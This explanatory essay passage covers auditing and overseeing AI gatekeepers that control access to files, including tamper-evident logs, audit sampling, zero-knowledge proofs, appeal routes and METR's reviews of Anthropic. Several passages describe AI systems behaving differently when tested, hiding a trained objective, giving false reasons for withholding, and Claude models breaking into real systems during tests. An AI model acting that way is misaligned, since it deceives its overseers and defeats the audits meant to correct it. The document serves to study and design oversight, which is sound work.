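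Emergencies can't wait for two signatures. If someone discovers at midnight that the assistant is showing salary files to the whole company, one person should be able to stop it. The restriction can then lapse after, say, three days unless a second person confirms it. But one person alone should not be able to open restricted files, even in a hurry, because the disclosure can't be undone once someone has read them.

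None of this protects an institution if both approvers work for the person who wants to hide something. Overseers therefore need access that nobody can remove by editing the gatekeeper's settings. *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (Congressional Research Service, 2011) notes that the executive branch largely determines what information is classified in the United States. The executive branch would also run the AI systems that control access to that information. ISOO's right to enter special access programs comes from an executive order, which a president can rewrite. A statute is harder to change because Congress has to agree.

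The access should also bypass the gatekeeper in practice. An inspector general with a legal right to every file can still miss one if she has to search for it through the agency's assistant. She needs a separate account that lets her read the stored files directly, on equipment the agency doesn't control. Otherwise she will be in the same position as the Senate staff who investigated the CIA on the CIA's own network. A company's board can write the same right into the bylaws and have an outside firm hold the account.

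This would give overseers a great deal of power and create another way for secrets to leak. Some limits are reasonable, such as restricting access to a few cleared staff and recording everything they open. But the institution's leaders shouldn't be able to tighten those limits by themselves.

### When an AI decision leaves no official record

Named officials and versioned rules are of little use if an agency can legally discard the evidence. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued on August 21, 2026, states that using an AI platform doesn't in itself create a federal record. Agencies need an approved schedule to destroy federal records, but not to discard other material.

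Whether AI material counts as a record depends on how the agency uses it. It probably counts if the agency relied on it in a decision, circulated it or built it into its own systems. Code and models that an agency writes or pays a contractor to write are records. An agency may also require staff to keep the prompts they use to search for files when answering a Freedom of Information Act request, as evidence of how they searched.

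The guidance treats several other things as probably not records:

- answers that the agency never acts on
- logs that employees keep only for their own convenience
- commercial software such as ChatGPT and Gemini, unless the agency significantly modifies it

Most of this is sensible. Historians and courts don't need a record of an employee asking a chatbot five questions and using none of the answers, and keeping everything would make the important records harder to find.

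The guidance doesn't exempt a gatekeeper's explicit rulings from recordkeeping requirements. If a system refuses an analyst's request for a file and the agency enforces that refusal, the agency has relied on the output in a decision. The agency's instructions to the system are probably records too, since they are part of how the agency does business, although the guidance doesn't discuss standing instructions specifically. However, if an agency needs a record for less than 180 days, it can destroy the record as soon as it stops needing it, unless a legal or financial obligation requires keeping it.

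The guidance handles the engineer's case worst. Suppose she worked for a federal agency, and its assistant wrongly told her that nothing relevant existed. She would believe the answer and do nothing, so it would look like a query result that nobody acted on. The agency's automatic log might still show which file the system had left out. But according to the National Archives, merely keeping such a log inside the AI system doesn't make it a record. It becomes one if, for example, the agency captures it for an investigation, but the agency would have no reason to investigate a denial that nobody had noticed.

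The National Archives probably didn't intend this. The memo covers only the Federal Records Act, sets no policy on AI governance or security, and takes its examples from research, summaries, drafting and meeting notes. It leaves each agency mainly responsible for deciding what counts as a record. An agency could therefore decide that every access decision counts, including a decision to leave a file out of an answer without saying so, but an agency with something to hide could decide the opposite.

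## How an AI gatekeeper can be audited

To find out whether an AI gatekeeper withholds too much, an auditor has to compare what people received with what the rules entitled them to receive. She can't rely on asking the gatekeeper, because it could withhold the same documents from her. A separate account with direct access to the stored files would let her see every document, but not who asked for it or what the gatekeeper told them. For that she needs a log of the gatekeeper's decisions and ways to check that the log is complete and accurate.

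Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define auditability as a system's capacity for systematic, independent evaluation against set standards, whether or not anyone can explain how it works. Good records can therefore make an opaque model auditable. However, the paper also reports that developers often regard keeping such records as optional and a waste of time.

### What the log has to record

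A usable log entry for the battery engineer's question might look like this.

| Field | Entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Safety report on the overheating fault", June 3, 10:42 | Whether the wording affected the outcome |
| Requester | Engineer, on the overheating investigation since June 1 | Whether the rules entitled her to the report |
| Rule version | Instruction 14, in force since May 2, with model version 6.1 | Which other decisions the same rule affected |
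| Material consulted | Nine documents, by reference number | Whether the search found the report at all |
| Decision | Withhold one document, treat eight as irrelevant | Whether the decision followed the rule |
| What was omitted | Report 211, labeled "legal claim" | Whether the label was right |
| Stated reason | "Nothing relevant exists" | Whether she got a true explanation |

The last two rows contradict each other, and ordinary software could search a million entries for the same contradiction. This works only if the log records the rule the system applied separately from the reason it gave, because a model pressed to explain a secret may give a false reason.

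The list of material consulted can leave out relevant files that the user isn't allowed to see. Many systems remove restricted files before the search starts, so the assistant never encounters them and its log shows only a search that found nothing. To record the omission, the software has to run each search twice, once with the user's permissions and once without access restrictions, and log the difference. The model should see only the results the user is allowed to see. The software that enforces decisions should also write the log, because a model's account of its decision can differ from what it did.

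A version number is useful only if someone has kept a description of that version. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that American agencies keep a dossier on the purpose, evaluations, monitoring and versions of each AI system they use in official decisions. It also proposes that a material change to the model require a new legal process, as amending a rule does. Under that proposal, a vendor could not replace a federal gatekeeper's model and leave the agency to discover the effects afterwards.

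Existing law may not require any of this inside a company. The EU's AI Act makes providers of high-risk systems keep logs and technical documentation. Verma and colleagues list hiring, policing and medical devices among the high-risk uses, and an assistant that searches a battery company's files doesn't clearly belong with them.

### Making changes to the log visible

Whoever runs the gatekeeper usually also controls its log, and could edit it before an audit. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who work with algorithmic systems about record-keeping. One respondent described colleagues who changed records en masse so that the records met performance targets, then changed them back after the audit.

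Cryptography can make such a change visible, though it can't prevent it. The basic tool is a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, while changing one comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same hash.

A hash chain uses this to tie the log entries together:

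1. The software hashes the first entry.
2. It combines that hash with the second entry and hashes the result.
3. It continues in the same way, so that each new hash depends on every entry so far.
4. Each evening it sends the latest hash to someone outside the company's control.

If H is the hash function, the hash after entry *n* is:

> hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entry *n*)

Suppose somebody edits entry 500 in a day's log of 2,500 entries. Hash 500 changes, which changes hash 501, and so on to the end, so the final hash no longer matches the one the outsider holds. Without the outsider's copy, the company could edit the entry, recompute the whole chain in seconds and show the auditor a log with no sign of the change.

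To check one entry in a chain, an auditor has to rehash every entry after it, so she needs all of them. A Merkle tree lets her check an entry without seeing the others. With eight entries, the software hashes each one, hashes the results in pairs (1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on), pairs those four hashes in the same way, and combines the last two into a single hash called the root. The outsider keeps the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company shows the auditor entry 3 and three hashes, which cover entry 4, the pair 1–2 and the group 5–8. She hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn, and checks that she arrives at the root.

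An auditor with permission to examine one case can confirm that its record is genuine without reading anyone else's. For a log of about a million entries, she would need only 20 hashes. If the software adds a random number to each entry before hashing it, she can learn practically nothing about the other entries from the hashes.

Neither method shows that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that every decision has an entry. If the gatekeeper never logs the answers it gives the board, the log will still pass every cryptographic check.

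One way to detect missing log entries is to give every requester a numbered receipt, even when the answer is "Nothing relevant exists". Because everyone gets one, a receipt doesn't reveal whether the gatekeeper withheld something. If a requester later gives her number to an auditor and the log has no matching entry, the auditor knows that a record is missing. Another way is to compare counts from separate systems. If the messaging software delivered 50,000 questions to the assistant and the log has 49,940 entries, someone has to explain the other 60. This works best if different teams run the two systems.

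### Four tests

With a trustworthy log, an auditor can start by reviewing a random sample of denials. If a fraction *p* of all denials are wrong, the chance that a randomly chosen denial is correct is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, this must be no more than 0.05, so the sample size has to be:

> n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

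| Share of denials that are wrong | Denials to review |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Reviewing 299 denials at four minutes each takes about 20 hours, which even a small office can manage. But if the auditor finds no mistakes, she can conclude only that the error rate is probably below 1%. A gatekeeper that issues 600,000 denials a year could still be making thousands of mistakes.

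The formula also assumes that the auditor recognizes every wrong denial she reads. If she recognizes only half, she needs 598 reviews instead of 299. She also needs far more reviews if the log doesn't list omissions. Suppose the assistant gives 50,000 answers a day, 2,500 of which leave something out, and 25 of those omissions are wrong. If the log lists omissions, she can sample from the 2,500 and needs 299 reviews. If it doesn't, she has to sample from all 50,000 answers and needs 5,990 reviews, or about 400 hours of reading.

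Random review is a poor way to catch somebody who deliberately withholds a few important documents. If three of 100,000 denials are part of a cover-up, a random sample of 299 has less than a 1% chance of including any of them. The auditor should also read every denial of certain kinds of requests, such as those from directors or overseers and those for safety reports.

An auditor can also send the same request from accounts that differ in only one respect, just as investigators have long tested landlords for discrimination by sending pairs of applicants who differ only in race. Two engineers on the overheating investigation should get the same report, whatever their seniority or nationality. If five directors should receive the same project reviews, requesting the reviews under each director's identity would show whether they do.

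An auditor should repeat each request, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose two test accounts ask for the same report, and one gets it in 19 of 20 attempts while the other gets it in 11 of 20. If the gatekeeper treated them alike, a gap at least that large would occur less than 1% of the time. The test accounts also have to look real, because someone could configure a gatekeeper to be more forthcoming with auditors' accounts. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software recognized test conditions and ran the engine more cleanly.

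Neither test finds documents that the search misses, since these leave no denial to review and may be missing for everyone. An auditor can test for such misses by planting documents. She might add 40 invented memos to the archive, each with a clear rule about who may read it, and then ask for them from accounts that should and shouldn't succeed. If the permitted accounts can find only 34, the system is losing 15% of what it should deliver. If a forbidden account finds one, she has discovered a false permit without exposing a real secret. The memos should cover dull subjects, since an invented report about a battery fire could alarm people who came across it. The auditor should keep a list of the memos and remove them afterwards. She can also search for real documents that she knows about from paper files or former employees.

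The remaining test is to replay old requests under new rules. A replay shows which people would have been refused documents they used, while comparing two versions of a rule across the archive shows which documents would become restricted. Suppose the auditor replays 10,000 requests from last year and 300 have different outcomes. The security office can explain 260 of these as intended results of the change. The other 40 are engineers' requests for safety reports, which the new rules would unintentionally block.

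Before testing a change, an auditor should replay the same past requests with nothing changed. If 100 outcomes differ anyway, much of the difference in the later test may be noise from the model. A fair replay also requires a copy of the archive as it was last year and the old model, which the vendor may have retired. Contracts can require the vendor to keep it. Replays would also provide a practical threshold for Caputo's proposal, since an agency could treat a model update as material if it changed more than a set share of past decisions.

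### Proving that a secret decision followed the rules

All these tests need an auditor who is allowed to see the decisions. Sometimes an institution also wants to reassure people who aren't allowed to see them, such as the public or its own staff. It can use cryptography to prove some facts about a decision to them without revealing the decision itself.

One way to audit an AI gatekeeper starts with a cryptographic commitment. The institution hashes its access rule together with a long random number and publishes the hash. Nobody can work out the rule from the hash, and the institution can't later claim it had a different rule, because that rule wouldn't match the hash.

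A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else. In the usual illustration, a color-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. His friend wants to prove that they differ without saying which is which. The man puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and his friend tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same color, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

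*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes combining cryptographic commitments with zero-knowledge proofs for automated decisions by governments and companies. The institution commits to its rule before any cases arrive. For each decision, it publishes commitments to the facts and the outcome, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to those facts, gives that outcome. Outsiders can then verify, without seeing the rule, that the institution applied it unchanged to everyone.

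This would have done little for the engineer, because her denial followed the rule and the rule was wrong. The method also works best for rules that programmers can write out exactly. If a language model decides which reports are relevant to her work, a proof could show at most that a specific model produced that judgment, not that the judgment was sensible. Producing such a proof for a large model also takes far more computation than running the model.

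*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018), by Frankle, Park and colleagues, deals with decisions that nobody logs, specifically secret American court orders that make technology companies hand over customers' data. Judges often seal these orders, so the public can't tell how many exist or whether investigators stay within them. In the proposed system, judges, investigators and companies each post cryptographic commitments to a public ledger as they act. They add zero-knowledge proofs that their actions are consistent, for example that the data an investigator demanded is what the judge approved. The courts can also calculate totals together without revealing individual orders to one another. In tests, the system ran efficiently at the scale of the federal courts.

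This design helps because several parties record the same event. If an investigator skipped a step, the company's entry would have no matching one, unless the company skipped it too. An institution could copy this by having the gatekeeper, the file store and the requester's software each post a commitment. This would help little if one administrator controlled all three.

### Looking for a hidden objective

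A gatekeeper trained to secretly serve someone might behave well whenever it detected signs of a test, so auditors would want to examine the model as well as its decisions.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue whatever the flawed scoring system used in its training would reward, and to avoid admitting it. Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed.

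An institution that rents a gatekeeper over the internet has about as much access as the fourth team. It could ask for more access in its contract, or require the vendor to give that access to an evaluator both sides trust. The experiment probably makes auditing look easier than it is, since the teams knew there was something to find and the objective had left traces in the training data.

Later researchers have automated these audits with AI agents and built collections of models with many planted behaviors. The agents find some behaviors and miss others, and a method that works on one model can fail on another whose behavior was planted differently. An audit therefore provides strong evidence of a hidden loyalty if it finds one, but fairly weak evidence that the model has none if it doesn't.

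### Who could do the auditing

Most existing auditors have some of what the job needs, but none was set up to examine AI gatekeepers.

| Auditor | What it can see | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit unit | What management lets it see | Report to management or the board | Works for the people it checks |
| Inspector general | By law, the agency's records | Investigate, recommend changes and report to Congress | Can't order changes |
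| Information Security Oversight Office | Agencies' classification programs | Order an agency to declassify information, unless the President overrules it | Relies on an executive order for its powers |
| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Records and systems of bodies that use surveillance powers | Approve or block warrants, then inspect how agencies use them | Covers surveillance, not staff access to files |
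| Outside evaluator | What its contract allows | Publish its findings | Can lose access if the client objects |
| Another AI system | Every entry in the log | Flag suspicious decisions | May have the gatekeeper's blind spots |

Internal auditors already understand the institution and can start right away. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders don't regard internal audits as credible, partly because organizations rarely share the results. Internal auditors are best suited to routine work, such as replaying requests before each rule change.

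Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner is the most useful model for a new body. The commissioner, a senior judge, and his fellow judicial commissioners must approve the most intrusive warrants before they take effect. His inspectors later visit the agencies, where officials are legally required to give them documents and access to systems. An AI gatekeeper's overseer could likewise approve major rule changes in advance and sample decisions later. However, the Prime Minister can remove sensitive material from the commissioner's annual report before Parliament sees it.

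American auditors inside the executive branch depend on the President's restraint. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once, without the 30 days' notice to Congress the law requires. In June 2026, as Caputo describes, the Supreme Court ended the 90-year-old rule that let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal. Congress would now struggle to create a federal AI auditor whom the President couldn't remove, unless it placed the auditor in its own branch, as it did with the Government Accountability Office.

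Only software could read every entry in a large log, but a software search can miss relevant entries. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. The search found three incidents but missed a set of relevant transcripts. Preparing for an outside audit exposed the gap before the auditor had read anything. In August 2026, staff gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found the missing transcripts, which contained a fourth incident.

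Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious. These known incidents tested the scan much as planted documents would, but four is a small sample. A scan that catches only 80% of incidents would still find all four about 41% of the time, assuming it catches each independently.

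Claude also reviewed the conduct of Claude models, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment. A second reader that doesn't tire is useful, but an institution that wants an independent check should use a model from another developer. To find out what the software misses, people should also read a random sample of the entries it didn't flag.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

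METR's reviews of Anthropic are a good test of what an outside evaluator can achieve. They concern the risks of Anthropic's models, not access to documents, but they have the same central difficulty because Anthropic controls the evidence. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors or competitors if made public, so the company shows it to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions.

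*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assesses the company's models. It was published in October 2025 with an internal review and a review by METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could see what the public version left out.

Outside review soon found a mistake. In May, METR (2026) reported that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the company's report. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

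On October 20, 2026, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers another part of Anthropic's risk reporting. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, though they thought its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

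Something similar happened in November with a different part of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private statements about how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under 2, thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, but readers didn't learn how close to 2 that estimate was or how uncertain it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's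 early-warning threshold.

METR had much more access for its own study of the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models.

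METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The public therefore knew that something was missing and roughly what it concerned.

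Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic in late November about the redactions. In a reply on December 4, White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, declined to give the committee the full report or the omitted information, because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee therefore had to rely on METR's judgment. Anthropic could reduce that problem without publishing anything by showing the same evidence to a second evaluator, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, with which it already works. If both evaluators independently reached the same conclusion, it would be more convincing than METR's judgment alone.

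### Cosmetic audits

Some critics think that arrangements like this one are worse than nothing because they look like oversight. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people are too close to Anthropic's, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

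METR's published findings are evidence against the harshest version of this criticism, because an evaluator that existed only to reassure people would probably not have called its client's evidence inadequate or suggested that the client had already crossed a warning threshold. But SE Gyges is right that METR has no authority over Anthropic. It can embarrass the company but can't force it to act. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss those supervisors.

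An institution could easily arrange a cosmetic audit of its gatekeeper. It could choose a friendly auditor, limit the audit to explicit refusals so that silent omissions never appear, and announce the visit a month ahead. The findings would be accurate but useless. Agencies would have more incentive to do this under another of Caputo's proposals, under which courts would defer to those that have properly audited their AI systems. He wants the audits to meet set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. Those standards would have to be strict, or a lenient audit would protect an agency in court.

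The best protection is to decide the consequences of an audit before anyone knows its results. A board might agree that if a review of 299 denials finds more than three mistakes, the gatekeeper goes back to its previous rules until someone fixes the problem. The board or an overseer should choose the auditor and the sample, and the auditor should at least be free to publish any restrictions management placed on the work.

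### Logs as surveillance

A log of every request also records what every employee wanted to know. If an engineer asks how to report a safety violation to a regulator, the log will contain her name, the time and the question. A manager who can read the log has a list of potential whistleblowers. Employees who suspect that he reads it will stop asking, even if he never punishes anyone.

In Chappidi and colleagues' survey of 100 people, 58 reported that record-keeping had changed their organization, and 50 of those considered the changes positive. But 23 reported that employees had tried to resist or evade it. Only 18 were concerned that their organization might reuse the records for other purposes. The researchers recruited the respondents online, and most had five years' experience or less, so the exact figures are weak evidence about other workplaces.

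If staff evaded the gatekeeper's log, this would harm the audit as well as the staff. Chappidi and colleagues describe "coffee badging", in which employees of a company that tracks attendance tap their card at the office door and soon leave. Similarly, someone avoiding the log would ask a colleague for the file instead. The log would then be missing the most sensitive requests, which an auditor most needs to see.

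Institutions can make audit logs less revealing, because auditors rarely need to know who made a request. To judge whether a denial was right, they need the requester's role, projects and clearance, so the log can replace the name with a random code. The code doesn't fully hide the requester's identity, since anyone at the company could guess who asked 30 questions about battery vents. Managers should have no access to individual entries, and the system should record every search of the log. Old entries should expire on a fixed date unless investigators need them.

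Deleting the names would protect privacy better, but then an auditor who found a wrong denial couldn't tell the person affected. An office outside the managers' control should therefore keep the list that links codes to names, and opening it should require the approval of two people. The auditor could then tell the engineer that the report existed and that she had a right to read it.

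## How a person can contest a denial

Auditors correct a wrong denial only if they happen to review it, which could take years. The engineer also knows things the log doesn't record, such as why she needed the report. But she can't appeal a denial she doesn't know about, so an appeals process is useless to her unless the company tells her that she may have been denied something.

### How much to tell the person

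Each of these notices would help her more than the one above it, and would give away more.

| Notice | What she can argue | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| "This answer may be incomplete. You can ask a person to check it." (on every answer) | Why she needs information on this subject | Nothing, because everyone gets it |
| "We withheld something relevant." | That she is on the investigation and should see it | That something exists |
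| "We withheld legal material." | That her work requires even legal material | The kind of secret, and perhaps that a lawsuit is coming |
| "We withheld report 211 under instruction 14. Write to the head of records." | That the instruction shouldn't cover a safety report | That this report exists and which rule restricts it |
| "We withheld report 211 because one page mentions a demand for compensation." | That one sentence doesn't make it a legal document | Part of the contents |

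The engineer could probably win in minutes with either of the last two notices, because she could point to the mistake. With the others, she has to hope the reviewer spots it. Caputo distinguishes understanding the reasons for a government decision from knowing which official is responsible for it. A notice that names an official without giving reasons reveals very little, but it still gives her someone to question.

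The fourth notice would be harmless for most office files. Only the first is safe when the file concerns an unannounced lawsuit or an investigation of the person asking. The US government already uses something similar. Since 1986, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) has let agencies respond to some requests as if certain records didn't exist, for example when a suspect doesn't know about a criminal investigation. Under 2012 Justice Department guidance, agencies include a standard paragraph in their responses to explain that the act excludes some records and that the paragraph's presence doesn't mean any exist.

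An institution can use standard wording to keep a secret from the requester, but it must tell the truth to whoever hears the appeal. When Muslim groups in Southern California sued for the FBI's records on them, the FBI misled the court about how many of these records it had. Judge Cormac Carney ruled in 2011 that the government may not mislead a court, even to protect national security.

An institution could also add notices to randomly chosen complete answers. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 answers leave something out, and the notice "This answer may be incomplete" appears on all 50 and on 190 (a fifth) of the other 950. A reader who sees it knows only that there is a 21% chance of an omission (50 ÷ 240). But about four in five appeals would be wasted on complete answers, and anyone could defeat the scheme by asking the same question repeatedly, unless the software always treated that question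 the same way. Putting the notice on every answer is simpler and reveals less.

### Challenges to a classification

Suppose the engineer worked for the Navy, had a Secret clearance, and learned that the report she wanted was classified Secret and that its holder wouldn't show it to her. She could find several official routes for contesting the refusal, but no one on any of them would decide whether she needs the report for her job.

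| Route | Who can use it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Classification challenge | Someone who already has access to the information | The label |
| Mandatory declassification review | Anyone who can describe the document | Whether the public can see it |
| FOIA request and appeal | Anyone | Whether the public can see it |
| Clearance appeal | Someone who has lost a clearance or failed to get one | Eligibility for access |

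The first route is for an "authorized holder" who thinks a label is wrong. The National Archives' *Classification Challenges* explains that the holder must write to the agency but only has to ask why the information has its label. The agency should respond within 60 days. If it refuses, or hasn't responded after 120 days, the holder can go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), whose members come from the departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, and the intelligence and national security leadership. The information stays classified in the meantime.

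The engineer can't use this route because she hasn't seen the report. The CIA also requires challengers to act in an official capacity, and it doesn't count historians or former officials with special access as holders, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Only people who can already read the document may therefore challenge its label, and they have little to gain from doing so.

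Perhaps for that reason, very few challenges reach the panel. ISOO reports one in fiscal year 2024, from someone at the NSA. The panel upheld the NSA's classification but told the agency to mark more precisely which portions were classified. The rules encourage holders to settle disputes informally, so there may have been many other objections that never became appeals.

### Declassification appeals and their backlog

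The engineer could ask for a mandatory declassification review, which requires the agency to consider whether a particular document still needs to be secret. If the agency refuses, or doesn't decide within a year, she can appeal to the panel. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) notes that agencies rarely respond within that time.

People who get a decision from the panel usually get at least a partial release. In fiscal year 2024, the panel released 20 of 33 documents in full and six in part, and upheld the agency on the other seven. The documents released in full made up only 140 of the 436 pages. The 79% rate of full or partial release can't be used to estimate how many secret documents are over-classified, because a small group of researchers files most of the appeals, according to LLRX, and they presumably know which documents are worth appealing.

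The wait is the larger problem. Those 33 documents came from 14 appeals, while about 1,200 more were pending. At 14 decisions a year, the panel would need about 86 years to decide them all. It also closed 44 appeals without a decision and received 34 new ones, so the backlog shrank by 24 that year. At that rate, it would take about 50 years to clear. Two of the decided appeals were numbered 2014-030 and 2015-002, which suggests that the people who filed them had waited about ten years.

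More than half of the panel's backlog exists because agencies missed their deadlines, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). Under new procedures from ISOO (2026), the panel may send these cases back to the agencies. An agency that let a year pass without a first decision then gets another year, plus 30 days. This could shorten the backlog without getting anyone a document sooner. However, the panel was unlikely to reach most of these cases soon anyway, and its staff will now track whether agencies meet the new deadlines.

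More promisingly, the panel's decisions now set precedents under the new procedures. Agencies have to update their classification guides to match each decision and tell the panel about other pending cases it might affect, so one person's successful appeal can also correct documents she never asked about.

Even a quick declassification review would be the wrong remedy for the engineer, because reviewers can release the report only if it is safe for everyone to read, including foreign governments. If the report describes a real weakness in a submarine's batteries, they should refuse her request, even though she may be the person who most needs to read it.

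A FOIA request has the same limitation. If the agency refuses, she can appeal within the agency, sue, or ask for help from the Office of Government Information Services (OGIS), which mediates but can't order a release. OGIS handled 6,061 cases in the year to September 2025 and closed 99% of its cases within 90 days (OGIS, 2026), but these figures don't measure how many people got their documents. A judge can review the refusal from scratch and read the document in private, but judges usually give great weight to an agency's sworn statements about national security. The panel also can't hear an appeal about information that is the subject of a pending federal court case (eCFR), so she would have to choose between court and the panel.

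### Clearance appeals after *Egan*

Losing a clearance does more harm than missing one document, and the procedure for contesting it is better. Under an executive order from 1995, the person is entitled to a written explanation as detailed as national security permits. She can hire a lawyer, reply, appear in person, and appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. If software put another person's court record in her file, this is her chance to show it. (An agency head can refuse these procedures by personally certifying that they would damage national security.)

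A person denied a security clearance can contest very little outside the executive branch. Thomas Egan lost his job as a laborer at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a clearance, citing his criminal record and his failure to disclose some of it. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board could check whether his job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether the denial was justified. The Court reasoned that deciding who can be trusted with secrets is a prediction, and that outsiders lack the expertise to second-guess it.

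This reasoning is weaker when the prediction comes from software. A court might sensibly defer to an experienced security officer, but an agency that relies on a model's score hasn't exercised the same expertise. Nobody knows yet whether courts will agree. People can still bring some constitutional claims. Later in 1988, the Court let a man sue the CIA on constitutional grounds for dismissing him after he said he was gay.

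None of these protections applies when an official lets the engineer keep her clearance but decides she has no need to know about a report.

### A lawyer who can see the secret

British courts have another way of dealing with secret evidence, which is to let a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, read it and argue on the person's behalf in a closed hearing. Parliament created the role in 1997 for immigration cases involving national security, and in 2013 it allowed closed hearings in civil cases generally.

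Kashif Tariq, an immigration officer, lost his clearance after police arrested his brother and a cousin in an investigation of a plot to bomb airliners. Police released the brother without charge, but a court later convicted the cousin. Tariq sued for discrimination, and the government sought to defend its decision with evidence he couldn't see. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court allowed this and held that the government didn't always have to tell him even the gist of the evidence. Two years earlier, the House of Lords had required the government to give people under control orders, which severely restricted their freedom, enough information to answer the case against them. British law can therefore let the government tell a person less about the evidence against them when their job is at stake than when their liberty is.

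After reading the secret evidence, the advocate can't discuss it with the person without permission. If a file accuses the engineer of copying a drawing on May 9, her advocate can't ask her where she was that day, and so might not learn that she was in the hospital. This restriction matters less in an appeal over access to a document, because the dispute is mostly about the document and her job. She could tell her advocate what she was working on, and the advocate could read report 211 and see that it was about safety.

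### European rights about automated decisions

If the battery company were in Germany, the engineer might look to two European laws. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When a company makes such a decision under a contract or with the person's consent, she has the right to give her side, contest the result and have a human intervene.

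The decision might count as solely automated even if the company points out that a clerk approved the label. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily, and the clerk relied almost entirely on the model's suggestion. But the engineer's challenge would probably fail because the decision must also have a significant effect, and missing one report at work usually isn't significant enough, unlike losing a loan or a job.

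Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (European Commission, *Article 86*). The right applies when the decision rests on the output of a system from the act's list of high-risk uses and significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers some decisions in which a human takes part, but it does not include a right to a different decision.

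Some workplace systems are on that list. *Employment Spotlight* (2026), a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, reports that a chatbot that tells new staff about company policies is not high-risk, but a system that assigns work according to a score for people's behavior is. An assistant that only checks whether the engineer is on a project list looks more like the chatbot. If it restricted her access to files because a score based on her late-night searches marked her as untrustworthy, she would have a much better case.

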